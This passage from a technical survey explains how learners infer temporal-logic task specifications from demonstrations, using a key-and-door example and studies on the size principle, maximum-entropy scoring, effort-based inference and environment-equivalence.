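They tested two versions of their score, one based on the states the demonstrator reached and one based on the actions the demonstrator chose. In the first test, an agent can try to reach a good state, but each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. The demonstrator always tries, aiming to satisfy G good. The good state appears in only one of three ten-step runs. The state-based score gave the contradiction "G false" the same value as G good, and in 18 of 20 searches the contradiction was the only formula left.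 With the action-based score, all 20 searches kept G good. Unlike in the demonstrations discussed so far, the demonstrator here attempted the task but mostly failed.

In the second test, a vacuum-cleaning robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. No search recovered this formula with either score. All of them returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz say the first of these is arguably a better description than the original formula, since it is simpler and produces the same behaviour. The behaviour is the same in their test, but a robot with another way to clean the room might behave differently under the two formulas. The action-based searches took about nine hours each on average, for an environment with 77 states.

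### What demonstrators leave out

If opening the door without the key were acceptable, some demonstrator would probably have done it. To formalize this, suppose each demonstration is drawn independently and uniformly from the traces that satisfy the intended formula. A formula φ that accepts |φ| traces then gives each of them a probability of 1/|φ|, so the probability of n particular demonstrations is (1/|φ|)ⁿ, provided φ accepts them all.

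A formula that accepts fewer traces therefore makes the demonstrations more probable, and its advantage grows with every demonstration. Psychologists call this the size principle, where "size" means the number of accepted traces rather than the length of the formula. The table shows how strongly the demonstrations favour the intended formula over weaker ones.

| Rival formula | Traces accepted | Odds for the intended formula after 2 demonstrations | After 5 |
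|---|---|---|---|
| true | 27 | 20 to 1 | 1,845 to 1 |
| F key, or F door | 19 | 10 to 1 | 318 to 1 |
| ¬door U key | 13 | 4.7 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| F key ∧ F door | 12 | 4 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| F(key ∧ F door) | 7 | 1.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

The entries for `true`, for instance, are (27/6)² and (27/6)⁵. The principle quickly makes very weak formulas implausible, but it takes much longer with close alternatives. It takes 20 demonstrations to reach odds of 20 to 1 against F(key ∧ F door), whereas one correctly labelled example of (door, key, door) would rule that formula out.

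The size principle also favours formulas that are too strong. The formula that lists the two demonstrations accepts only two traces and the intended formula accepts six, so the data favour the list by (6/2)², or 9 to 1. To avoid this, the learner needs a prior, a weight for each formula before it sees any data. For example, the prior could halve with every additional subformula. The list has 14 distinct subformulas and the intended formula has six, so this prior favours the intended formula by 2⁸, or 256 to 1. Combined with the data, this gives odds of about 28 to 1 for the intended formula.

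The same prior favours F door over the intended formula by 16 to 1. After two demonstrations, the likelihood favours the intended formula by 10 to 1, so F door is still ahead. A third demonstration raises that likelihood ratio to about 32 to 1, which puts the intended formula ahead. When the prior favours small formulas and the likelihood favours strong ones, more demonstrations can change which formula is more probable, but the learner still has to choose the prior.

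### Comparing demonstrators with a random actor

Counting traces works only if there are finitely many, and it treats every trace as equally easy to produce. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead fix the length of the runs and use the probability that random actions satisfy the formula. Let r be that probability, let s be the rate at which demonstrators satisfy the formula, and let p be the probability that random actions produce a particular trace. They give that trace the likelihood

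- p × s/r, if it satisfies the formula
- p × (1 − s)/(1 − r), if it violates the formula.

They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond the required success rate. Starting from the random actor's behaviour, this raises the probability of every success by the same factor and lowers the probability of every failure by another. If demonstrators always succeed and the random actor is equally likely to produce any of the 27 traces, the intended formula gives each valid trace a likelihood of (1/27) ÷ (6/27) = 1/6, the same as under the size principle.

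To score a formula, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate s as the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy it. The formula's posterior probability is then approximately proportional to

exp(n × [s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))]).

The expression in square brackets measures how far the demonstrators' success rate is from the random actor's. On its own, it would give a formula and its negation the same score, because it is also large when demonstrators do much worse than random. The method therefore assigns zero probability to any formula that demonstrators satisfy less often than a random actor does. When every demonstration satisfies the formula, the score is (1/r)ⁿ, so two demonstrations again favour the intended formula over `true` by about 20 to 1.

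This score can tolerate mistakes, unlike a requirement that every demonstration fit. Suppose nine of ten runs satisfy the intended formula and the tenth is (door, key, door). All ten satisfy F door, but random runs satisfy F door so often that the score still favours the intended formula by about 1,100 to 1. But all ten runs also satisfy F(key ∧ F door), and the score favours this formula over the intended one by about 19 to 1. If the tenth run had been valid, the score would have favoured the intended formula by 4.7 to 1.

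Comparing demonstrations with random actions also prevents a rule from scoring well just because it describes the environment. If a low battery always stays low, as in Roy's drone example, random runs satisfy the rule "a low battery stays low" as often as demonstrations do, so it scores no better than `true`.

This score has no penalty for long formulas. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several formulas accept the same demonstrations and each is stronger than the next, the strongest scores best. Their search uses this to skip calculating r for many of the weaker ones. But if the hypothesis class included the list of the two key-and-door demonstrations, the list would also score better than the intended formula, just as it does under the size principle without a prior. The hypothesis class therefore has to exclude such formulas.

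In a test of the method on the grid with lava and water, the robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and it received five demonstrations of the rule about drying off. A small grammar provided 930 candidate formulas. The search calculated the random success rate for 172 of them and returned exactly the drying rule in about 95 seconds. This is a good result for five demonstrations, but it comes from a single scenario in which the grammar could express the rule and the operator gave the demonstrations to convey it.

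### When demonstrators have a favourite

Both methods assume that demonstrators spread their successes over everything the task allows, either evenly or in proportion to what random actions would produce. Suppose someone always takes the key, waits a step and opens the door. After ten identical runs, the size principle favours key ∧ X X door over the intended formula by 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1, because key ∧ X X door accepts three traces and the intended formula accepts six. But key ∧ X X door rejects valid runs such as (–, key, door).

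If the demonstrator chose evenly and independently among the runs allowed by the intended formula, the chance of ten identical runs would be 1 in 6⁹, or about one in ten million. The repetition therefore suggests that either the formula or the assumption about how the demonstrator chose the runs is wrong. The runs alone can't show whether the demonstrator has a habit or is following a rule.

Correlated examples cause the same problem for people learning a category. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee) describes someone who tries four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, and finds that all have about 4.5% alcohol. This would be strong evidence that beer contains between 4% and 5% alcohol if the four were independent draws from all beers, but they were all Australian, and a Belgian beer may have 8.5%.

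Navarro and colleagues propose a compromise between treating every example as an independent draw from the category ("strong sampling") and using examples only to rule hypotheses out ("weak sampling"). An example is an independent draw with probability θ, and otherwise it provides no new information. In the key-and-door example, each demonstration that satisfies φ then has the likelihood

(1 − θ)/27 + θ/|φ|.

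This is the size principle when θ is 1, while setting θ to 0 gives every formula that fits the same likelihood. With θ = 0.1, the ten identical runs favour key ∧ X X door over the intended formula by only 18 to 1, down from 1,024 to 1 when θ is 1. But they also favour the intended formula over `true` by only 20 to 1, down from 3.4 million to 1. A learner with a small θ is therefore less likely to mistake a habit for a rule, but it needs more demonstrations to reject weak formulas.

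In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most people generalised as if they assumed a mixture of the two kinds of sampling, but the proportions varied widely between people. There is no obvious value of θ for robot demonstrations either, because it should depend on how varied the demonstrators' habits are, which a learner may not know.

### Edited demonstrations and unlabelled runs

Changing a demonstration slightly can produce more useful failures than acting at random. Each of the two key-and-door demonstrations has three steps, and each step has two alternatives, so there are 12 ways to change a single step. Nine of these changes produce failures, including (door, key, door) and (key, –, –), the pair that rules out all six weaker rivals.

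The other three changes produce valid runs. For example, changing the middle step of (key, –, door) to "door" gives (key, door, door). An edited run is therefore a success 25% of the time here, slightly more often than a random run. Failures close to a success are more informative, but editing a success doesn't make failure more likely. A learner could instead treat runs as failures if they would have been easier for the demonstrator, but this requires an assumption about effort.

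A learner that doesn't know which runs failed can treat them all as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Suppose it records thousands of random key-and-door runs and knows that 22% of them succeeded, but not which ones. The success rate rules out `true`, which accepts every run, and F door, which accepts 70%. It doesn't identify the task, however, because 12,650 sets of six traces contain both demonstrations, and each set makes up 22% of random runs. Without the success rate, the learner can't even rule out `true`, since every run might have been a success. It therefore has to estimate the rate from another source, such as a small labelled sample.

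Edited and random runs are safer to use if someone labels them first. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the learner looks for a run that its current formula and another candidate classify differently, and a teacher labels that run as acceptable or not. Either label eliminates one of the two formulas. For example, to choose between F(key ∧ F door) and the intended formula, the learner would need a label for a run like (door, key, door).

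The paper tested this on 36 formulas, with a program in place of the teacher. When the learner compared its formula with every other remaining candidate, it found the right formula each time. On average it needed fewer than seven questions in addition to ten initial labelled traces, even though some tests had millions of candidates. These results assume that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the size of the right formula is known to within one.

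The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". A correct hint like this is evidence against formulas that are too weak, and correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. If the learner uses a hint only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first, a wrong hint slows it down. If it uses the hint to exclude formulas, a wrong hint can make it miss the right one. The paper suggests that a large language model could translate hints into formulas, but does not test this.

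A language model could also propose failed runs directly, but a person would have to check them too. Its training data may well show that people usually take a key before opening a door, but not whether this task forbids opening a door that is already unlocked.

### What real labels add

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) extended their earlier method, which used only successes, to learn from labelled failures as well. The formulas still join "always", "eventually" and ordering clauses with "and". The learner returns a probability for each formula.

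They use a substitute for the size principle that doesn't require counting traces. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one combination satisfies it. So when a successful demonstration satisfies two formulas, its likelihood under the longer one doubles with each additional clause. The intended key-and-door formula has two clauses, so after two demonstrations it is favored over `true` by a factor of 4² = 16, close to the factor of 20 that the size principle gives.

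This shortcut can reward clauses that exclude no traces. Adding F key to the intended formula does not change which traces it accepts, because ¬door U key already requires the key. But the extra clause still doubles the likelihood of each demonstration.

Shah and colleagues compared this likelihood with one that ignores the number of clauses. In a simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. Without the reward for extra clauses, the learner assigned more probability to simple, uninformative formulas that fitted every demonstration, and it was worse at recovering the full specification. The test used only successful demonstrations, so the improvement came from the likelihood, not from labelled failures.

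When a run is labeled a failure, the likelihood heavily penalizes formulas that accept it and gives nearly equal values to formulas that reject it. Learning from both kinds of label was tested on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft and a varying number of enemies. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a set time, and losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The learner trained on 18 exercises and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six, repeating this until it had made predictions for all 24.

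The table shows weighted F1 scores, which combine how often a predicted verdict is right with how many of the actual verdicts the learner finds. A perfect score is 1. The two versions of the learner use different priors over orderings, and the second version's prior favours longer chains of subtasks.

| Learner | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Limited losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula learner, first version | 0.674 | 0.712 | 0.877 |
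| Formula learner, second version | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.877 |
| Neural networks, all four versions | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.481 |

The formula learner did better on all three objectives, but the neural networks were a weak comparison. Shah and colleagues report that the networks tended to predict whichever outcome was most common in training. The networks' scores match what a constant guess would score if 16 of the 24 exercises had the same verdict on each of the first two objectives, and 15 on the third. Shah and colleagues also did not compare the formula learner with a version trained only on the successes, so the study does not show how much the failures helped.

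When the first version learned from all 24 exercises, its formulas scored 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959 on those same exercises. These scores show that the formulas fit the data, but not how well they would predict new verdicts. The formulas also contained requirements unrelated to the objective. The formula for limiting friendly losses required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy aircraft and the strike aircraft to release their weapons. Shah and colleagues explain that these events often occurred in exercises that met the objective.

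More labelled failures would not remove these extra requirements, because a formula that is too strict already rejects every failure that the correct formula rejects. The learner would need to see an exercise that the expert judged to have met the objective, in which few friendly aircraft were lost and the strike aircraft never released their weapons.

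## What does the demonstrator's effort reveal?

If someone walks past an unlocked door, fetches a key and comes back to open the door, they probably had a reason for the extra walk. A learner that assumes demonstrators avoid unnecessary effort can treat the detour as evidence that the task required getting the key first. It can also infer which runs would fail without being shown any failures. Under the same assumption, a run much easier than the demonstrated one must violate the task, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it.

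Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) built a learner on this assumption in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. A longer journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, adds an experiment on a physical robot. They model the demonstrator as choosing a run ξ to

minimise c(ξ) subject to ξ ⊨ φ,

where c(ξ) is the cost of the run, such as its length, and φ is the task. The run must also respect constraints that the learner already knows, such as where it starts and how the robot can move.

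Suppose the key-and-door task takes place in a straight corridor, with the door 1 metre and the key 3 metres from the entrance. Only walking takes effort, and a run can have any number of steps. The demonstrator walks to the key and back to the door, 5 metres in all. The table shows the shortest walk that satisfies each of the seven formulas from the first section.

| Formula | Shortest walk |
|---|---|
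| true | 0 m |
| F door | 1 m |
| F key | 3 m |
| ¬door U key | 3 m |
| F key ∧ F door | 3 m |
| F(key ∧ F door) | 5 m |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door | 5 m |

If the demonstrator took the shortest walk that the task allowed, this one successful run rules out all of the first five formulas, without any labelled failures.

The demonstrator's effort in the corridor does not distinguish F(key ∧ F door) from the intended formula, and it wouldn't in most other buildings either. For any run that satisfies F(key ∧ F door), leaving out every door opening before the first key produces a run that satisfies the intended formula. Both formulas therefore require the same minimum effort, unless leaving out an opening increases the effort.

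### How much optimality to assume

In Chou and colleagues' setting, a proposition is true when the robot is inside some region of space, such as a box around a coffee machine. A run then involves two kinds of choice: which regions to visit or avoid and when, and what path to follow while doing so. Chou and colleagues always assume that the path is at least approximately locally optimal, meaning that no small change would make it cheaper without changing which regions it visits or avoids. They consider three assumptions about the choice of regions:

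- **Feasibility:** the run satisfies the formula, but it may visit or avoid regions for no reason.
- **Spec-optimality:** the run does not visit or avoid a region at a cost unless the formula requires it.
- **Global optimality:** no run that satisfies the formula is cheaper.

A learner that assumes only feasibility has no reason to reject `true`. Assuming global optimality rules out far more specifications, but checking it means searching through every alternative run. Spec-optimality is easier to check because the learner compares the demonstrated run only with slightly changed versions of it.

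The formal definition treats a point on the edge of a region as either inside or outside it. This matters because a shortest path that goes out of its way to visit a region usually just touches the edge. A run is 1-spec-optimal for a formula if at least one of these conditions holds for every proposition and every time step:

1. The path would remain locally optimal if it no longer had to be inside (or outside) that region at that step.
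2. The formula would become false if the proposition's truth value at that step were switched.
3. The run does not permit the switch, because it is not on the region's edge at that step.

For a larger number μ, the definition applies the same test to sets of up to μ propositions and steps, switched together.

Chou and colleagues illustrate the three assumptions with a task that requires visiting region 1 and then region 2, written (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ F p₂. The demonstrator minimises path length between a fixed start and a fixed goal. One demonstration has five states and visits region 1 at the second and region 2 at the fourth. It satisfies the weak formula F p₁ ∨ F p₂, but it is not 1-spec-optimal for that formula, because the demonstrator could skip either region, still satisfy the formula by visiting the other, and take a shorter path.

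The same run is globally optimal for F p₁ ∧ F p₂, which allows either order, because region 1 is on the way to region 2, so it provides no evidence about the order. A second demonstration starts from a point where visiting region 2 first would have been shorter. The second run is still spec-optimal for F p₁ ∧ F p₂, since that formula requires both visits, but it is not globally optimal for it. A learner can therefore infer that the order matters only by using global optimality together with the second run.

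Chou and colleagues prove that the sets of consistent formulas are nested. If μ is greater than ν, then

φ_global ⊆ φ_μ-spec ⊆ φ_ν-spec ⊆ φ_feasible.

For example, φ_global is the set of formulas that make every demonstration globally optimal. A globally optimal run is always spec-optimal, because otherwise one could drop a costly visit, still satisfy the formula, and get a lower-cost run. The other inclusions hold because a larger μ only adds conditions and every level requires the run to satisfy the formula.

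A smaller set of candidate formulas is better only if it still contains the right one. If the demonstrator was careless, the demonstration may be feasible but not globally optimal under the right formula, and the strongest assumption, global optimality, then excludes that formula.

None of the three assumptions excludes formulas that are too strong. A formula that accepts only the demonstrated run always makes that run globally optimal, because it allows no alternative. The learner needs another reason to reject such formulas, as it does with the size principle, and Chou and colleagues use formula size.

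### Searching for an easier way

Chou and colleagues do not require demonstrators to be perfect. They assume that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest run that does the task, where δ is a number the learner knows or estimates. Any run that costs less than c(demonstration)/(1 + δ) must then be a failure. Their algorithm uses this to test candidate formulas:

1. Start with a size limit of one and an empty set N of failed runs.
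2. Ask a solver for a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies and every run in N violates. If there is none, raise the size by one and try again.
3. For each demonstration, search for a run that satisfies the formula, respects the known constraints, and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.
4. If the search finds such a run, add it to N and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the formula.

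If the assumption about effort is correct, each run in N really is a failure, unlike the runs that Roy and colleagues generate when searching for a tightest formula.

In the corridor, the solver might first propose F door. The search would find the 1-metre walk to the door, and the loop would add that walk to N. If the solver later proposed F key ∧ F door, the search would find a 3-metre walk that opens the door on the way to the key.

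The solver in step 2 can also work out where the regions are. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution satisfies. A path of minimum length stays straight unless a constraint forces it to bend, so a bend that the known constraints don't explain is evidence that the path is touching the edge of an unknown region. If the demonstrated path is only roughly optimal, the solver looks for regions for which the path comes as close as possible to satisfying the conditions.

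### What the loop guarantees

When the cost function is known, Chou and colleagues prove that the loop returns a formula that makes every demonstration globally optimal, or optimal to within δ, if the learner's language contains one. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The search in step 3 finds a cheaper run whenever one exists.
- Each demonstrated path is locally optimal, given the regions it visits and avoids.
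- The right formula, regions and cost function are among those the learner considers.

The loop raises the size only when no formula of the current size works, so it also returns the shortest formula that works. As worded, this corollary guarantees only the shortest formula that the demonstrations satisfy, and that formula could be trivial. The proof supports the more useful claim that the result is the shortest formula that also makes the demonstrations optimal.

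Even this may not be the intended formula. In the corridor, F(key ∧ F door) also makes the demonstration optimal. With the usual operators, it is smaller than the intended formula, so the loop stops before reaching the intended one.

Adding the spec-optimality conditions to step 2 leaves the loop with fewer bad candidates to reject. Chou and colleagues prove that the loop still finds a suitable formula if the demonstrations are globally optimal. A demonstration that is only within δ of the optimum might include an unnecessary visit, and the conditions could then exclude the right formula.

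The first assumption can also fail for robots with complicated dynamics. Chou and colleagues plan a run for a simplified model of the robot and then adjust it with a nonlinear optimiser. They acknowledge that this search is incomplete, meaning it may not find a solution even when one exists. If it misses a run that takes less effort, the loop can stop at a formula that is too weak. A complete planner would avoid this but take longer.

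If the cost function is unknown, an outer loop runs the algorithm with one candidate cost function after another until one succeeds. There may be infinitely many candidates, so the procedure may never finish.

### Allowing for wasted effort

The result also depends on δ. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor walks 6 metres instead of 5. With δ = 0, the loop treats every walk shorter than 6 metres as a failure, so it rejects the intended formula because the 5-metre walk satisfies it.

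The correct value is δ = 0.2, since 6/1.2 = 5. Any value from 0.2 up to just below 1 gives the same result, because it puts the cutoff above 3 metres and no higher than 5. The loop rejects every formula that allows a 3-metre walk and keeps the ones that need 5 metres. With δ = 1, the cutoff is 3 metres, and the loop no longer rejects F key ∧ F door.

Chou and colleagues make a similar argument about their two regions. Many formulas have best runs of equal cost, so the formulas fall into a few groups by cost, and an approximate δ is enough if the groups are far apart. They conclude that suboptimal demonstrations usually distort the formula's structure less than the estimated edges of the regions. But the gaps between groups depend on the environment. If the door were 2.9 metres from the entrance, the route would be 3.1 metres with the key first and 3 metres in the reverse order. A δ of 0.04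 would then be enough to hide the order requirement.

To estimate δ, they suggest asking the demonstrator to repeat the task. They fit a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to describe the smallest of many random values, to the costs of these runs. The fitted distribution's lower limit is an estimate of the lowest possible cost. They then compare the lowest observed cost with this limit.

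In a test of this method on 25 simulated runs of a simple task, the lowest cost of any run was 3.274 and the true optimum was 3.25. The estimated optimum, after a cautious adjustment for uncertainty, was 3.248. This gave δ = 0.008, slightly above the true value of 0.007. The estimate of δ should err on the high side, because too low a value can eliminate the right formula. But the test covered only one simulated task, in which the runs' costs varied around the right optimum, whereas a person's repeated runs might all waste effort in the same way.

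### How the method did in experiments

Chou and colleagues compared their method with TeLEx, the learner that fits the numbers in a template as tightly as it can. A simulated demonstrator took the shortest path from a start to a goal that passed through a box. Both methods were given the form of the formula, "eventually visit the box", and had to find the box. Chou and colleagues' method recovered it exactly. Over repeated runs, TeLEx found several different boxes, all of which fitted the path tightly.

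Their method uses the path's departure from a straight line, while TeLEx only measures how closely a box fits the path. The comparison favours their method because the demonstrator minimised exactly the cost function it assumed. It shows that effort can provide information that tightness of fit does not, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when the demonstrator has other priorities.

Another test used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a robot arm preparing a drink. The arm must press a button on a tap to fill a cup, grasp the cup, and then take it to a customer. To avoid spills, it must keep its hand at a suitable angle once it grasps the cup. The learner had approximate locations for the regions. It also had two irrelevant propositions to choose from, one for a different cup and one for an area where the arm could hand over the drink.

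The loop produced three candidates, taking about 30 minutes for each. The third was the correct formula.

| Candidate | Required order | When the arm must hold the safe angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | button and cup in either order, then customer | from reaching the customer |
| 2 | button and cup in either order, then customer | from grasping the cup |
| 3 | button, then cup, then customer | from grasping the cup |

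The last column follows the formulas as printed. For the first candidate, the paper describes the angle rule as starting at the cup, but in the formula it starts at the customer.

Each rejected candidate allowed a run that took less effort, for example one that grasped the cup before pressing the button. With δ = 0.7, such a run had to take less than 59% of the demonstration's effort for the candidate to be rejected. Only one of the two demonstrations provided evidence against the second candidate, because in the other, pressing the button first was already the order that took the least effort. Chou and colleagues found the same in a test with two floor plans, where only one revealed part of the required order.

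The final formula mentions neither irrelevant proposition, even though both demonstrations passed through the handover area. Chou and colleagues say this is because passing through that area did not add to the cost, so the learner didn't need a requirement to explain it, and because a formula of size 11 had no room for another clause. The correct formula fits in that size because it uses two operators they had added to the language, one for "not before" and one for "from then on".

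In a third test, a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner had to find the formula, the regions and the weights in the cost function. With one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the regions. Its formula required visiting the proposition meant for the building and prohibited visiting one meant for a required region. The learner had no labels for the regions, and one run did not show which of the four boxes should touch the ground. With two or more demonstrations, it found the correct formula, and with all four it also recovered the cost weights and the exact regions. Learning all three took 44 minutes.

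The journal version's experiment used one human demonstration, again recorded in virtual reality. The task was to put a can of soup in a small box and deliver the box while keeping it upright, then deliver a packet of crackers somewhere else. Of the 15 propositions, nine were about being close to irrelevant objects. The loop rejected 13 candidates before returning the correct formula, which took five minutes in total. A physical robot arm then used the formula to do the task in a room where the furniture and objects were in different places.

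This is an impressive result from a single demonstration, but Chou and colleagues gave the learner a lot of information, including the cost function and how to measure every proposition. To speed up the search, they also limited it to four copies of "and", four of a special operator, one "not before" and one "eventually". The special operator requires one thing to happen at some point and another to be true whenever the first happens. The correct formula uses every copy except the "eventually".

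At least two of the rejected candidates also required the arm to come close to a mustard bottle, which had been in the demonstrator's way. The loop rejected them because they left out real requirements. If the mustard requirement were added to the correct formula, no lower-effort run could refute the result, because the demonstration satisfies it and adding a requirement never reduces the minimum effort needed. The learner avoided this formula because it would need a fifth "and".

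### When effort misleads

An efficient demonstrator provides no evidence for a requirement that takes no extra effort to meet. If someone enters the corridor from the other end, they reach the key before the door, and the walk is the same whether or not the task requires that order. Likewise, if the shortest path already stays away from a hazard, the demonstration does not show whether the task includes a safety rule against going near it.

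Habits cause the opposite error. Suppose the task is only to open the door, 1 metre from the entrance, but the demonstrator always fetches the key first. The learner sees a 5-metre walk and concludes that the task requires the key. Only a δ of at least 4 would prevent this. Repeating the demonstration wouldn't reveal the problem, because every repetition includes the same detour. The estimated minimum would be about 5 metres and the estimated δ close to zero, so the learner would confidently reject F door.

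The learner can also be wrong about what takes the demonstrator effort. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box can reach a door by a steep 10-metre staircase or a 14-metre ramp that passes a coffee machine, and takes the ramp. If the learner measures effort by distance alone, it may infer that the task requires a visit to the coffee machine. Learning the cost function from the demonstrations helps only if steepness is among the quantities the learner considers. In the quadrotor test, the learner was given the relevant quantities and had to find only their weights.

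Chou and colleagues suggest that δ can compensate for an imprecise cost function. In this example, a δ of 0.4 would stop the learner from treating the ramp as a requirement, but it would also make the learner miss any real requirement that added less than 40% to the cost of a run. Chou and colleagues leave to future work both demonstrators who accept extra cost to reduce risk and mislabelled demonstrations. Methods for faulty recordings, such as Fahim and colleagues', deal with a different problem, since a sensor can accurately record an unnecessary detour.

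Assuming that demonstrators minimize effort also changes how a learner should interpret repetition. If demonstrators choose at random among valid runs, ten identical runs are strong evidence for a narrow rule. But if one run takes less effort than any other, a demonstrator who always minimizes effort will repeat it every time they start from the same place, however many other runs the task allows. The nine repetitions then add no evidence about the task. The learner would gain more from a demonstration that starts somewhere else, where a different run takes the least effort.

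## Which specifications does the environment make indistinguishable?

Starting a demonstration from a different state helps distinguish candidate formulas only if the environment permits a run on which they disagree. If the door stays locked until the demonstrator takes the key, the demonstrator can't open the door before taking the key, whatever the starting state.

A trace is reachable if the environment's dynamics allow some behaviour to produce it, whether or not that behaviour is sensible or successful. Two formulas are environment-equivalent if they agree on every reachable trace, even if they disagree on unreachable ones.

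### What a locked door hides

With the lock, every "door" in a trace must come after a "key". That leaves 14 of the 27 three-step traces, consisting of the eight in which the door never opens and the six that satisfy the intended formula. The table shows how many traces each formula accepts with and without the lock. It also includes ¬door W key, the weaker version of ¬door U key that does not require anyone to take the key.

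| Formula | Accepted, out of all 27 | Accepted, out of the 14 reachable |
|---|---|---|
| true | 27 | 14 |
| ¬door W key | 14 | 14 |
| F key | 19 | 13 |
| ¬door U key | 13 | 13 |
| F door | 19 | 6 |
| F key ∧ F door | 12 | 6 |
| F(key ∧ F door) | 7 | 6 |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door | 6 | 6 |

The intended formula now accepts the same six traces as F door, F key ∧ F door, and F(key ∧ F door), so no number of demonstrations in this building can distinguish the four. Labelled failures don't help either, since all four reject the same eight reachable traces.

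Every run in the building satisfies the formula ¬door W key. The formula rejects 13 of the 27 traces, so it is not a tautology. But the lock prevents all 13, so a learner that returned this formula would have described the lock rather than the task.

Even if someone correctly labelled all 14 reachable traces, each of the 13 unreachable traces could still be a success or a failure. That leaves 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of successful traces that fit the labels. A learner that prefers small formulas would return F door. A learner that searches for the tightest formula of size up to six would return the intended formula if given all six successes. The second learner is correct here, but it would return the same formula if the task were only to open the door.

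A teacher who knows the task can say whether (door, key, door) would be acceptable, even though the building forbids that run. To ask that question, the learner has to know that the trace is unreachable, not just absent from the demonstrations. If the learner has a model of the building, it can use a model checker to test whether every run satisfies φ ↔ ψ, which is true exactly when φ and ψ are environment-equivalent.

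Environment-equivalence depends only on which runs are possible, however unlikely they are. If the lock fails once in a thousand attempts, the four formulas are no longer environment-equivalent, but a learner may see a great many runs before one distinguishes them.

### Runs that are possible but never worth making

Formulas can also be indistinguishable when the door is unlocked. Suppose the corridor from the previous section is 4 metres long. Someone who enters from the west reaches the door after 1 metre and the key after 3. Someone who enters from the east reaches the key after 1 metre and the door after 3. The table gives the shortest walk that satisfies each formula.

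| Formula | From the west, unlocked | From the east, unlocked | From the west, locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| F key | 3 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| ¬door U key | 3 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| F door | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| F key ∧ F door | 3 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| F(key ∧ F door) | 5 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door | 5 m | 3 m | 5 m |

An efficient demonstrator following the intended formula walks 5, 3 and 5 metres in the three cases. The walk from the east leaves the same four formulas tied as the locked door does. But from the east, an agent could walk past the key, open the door and then go back for the key. That run takes 5 metres instead of 3, so no efficient demonstrator makes it. The environment still allows that run, and labelling it a failure would rule out both F door and F key ∧ F door.

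Even if we assume that demonstrators save effort, we can't tell from their demonstrations whether a run that takes more effort would also succeed. Two formulas can therefore disagree about many reachable traces and still explain the same demonstrations equally well. A run labelled as a success or failure can distinguish them, and so can a demonstration from a starting state where the two formulas have different lowest-effort successful runs.

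A new starting position is not enough to distinguish some pairs. F(key ∧ F door) and the intended formula require the same walk in every column. One could instead start a run with the door already opening, since the demonstrator can then succeed only if the task is F(key ∧ F door). If the task is the intended formula, no run can succeed, and the learner would have to treat the missing demonstration as evidence.

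### Two floor plans

Chou and colleagues tested how a second environment helps. A simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. These were in different places in the two floor plans, and the learner knew where everything was. The learner ran the loop described earlier, using a language with operators for "not before" and "never".

The learner first received one demonstration, from the second floor plan. It stopped at its first candidate of size 14, which required the robot to

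- avoid both obstacles
- visit the coffee machine and the goal at some point
- visit the mug before the coffee machine.

The candidate did not require the coffee machine before the goal. In this floor plan, adding that requirement does not make the best run any worse, so the demonstration was optimal for both the candidate and the correct formula. Both formulas have size 14, so the learner could not use size to choose between them. It might have returned the correct formula, but only by luck.

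Chou and colleagues then added a demonstration from the first floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. Visiting the goal first would have been more efficient, so the detour was evidence that the order mattered. The learner's first candidate formula required visiting all three places in any order. The search found a more efficient run that satisfied this formula, and the next candidate was correct. They then used the correct formula to plan a route through a new floor plan.

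The test involved one task and two hand-built floor plans, so it doesn't show how often a second environment would be enough.

### What a policy reveals about a reward machine

Researchers have proved more about identifiability for rewards than for formulas. The closest case to a temporal formula is a reward machine, a finite automaton whose states, called nodes, track progress through a task. When a proposition becomes true, the machine can move to another node and produce a reward.

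In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study a learner that sees how likely the demonstrator is to take each action in each state, after each sequence of propositions the environment can produce. The learner does not see the rewards or the nodes. They assume the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so better actions are more likely but every action sometimes occurs.

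They call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if both lead to the same action probabilities after every possible history. No algorithm can tell policy-equivalent machines apart from this kind of data. Their algorithm compares pairs of histories. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two histories, the machine must be at a different node after each. They call such pairs negative examples, although neither history has to be a failure. A SAT solver then looks for the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different nodes, and a further step finds rewards that explain the behaviour.

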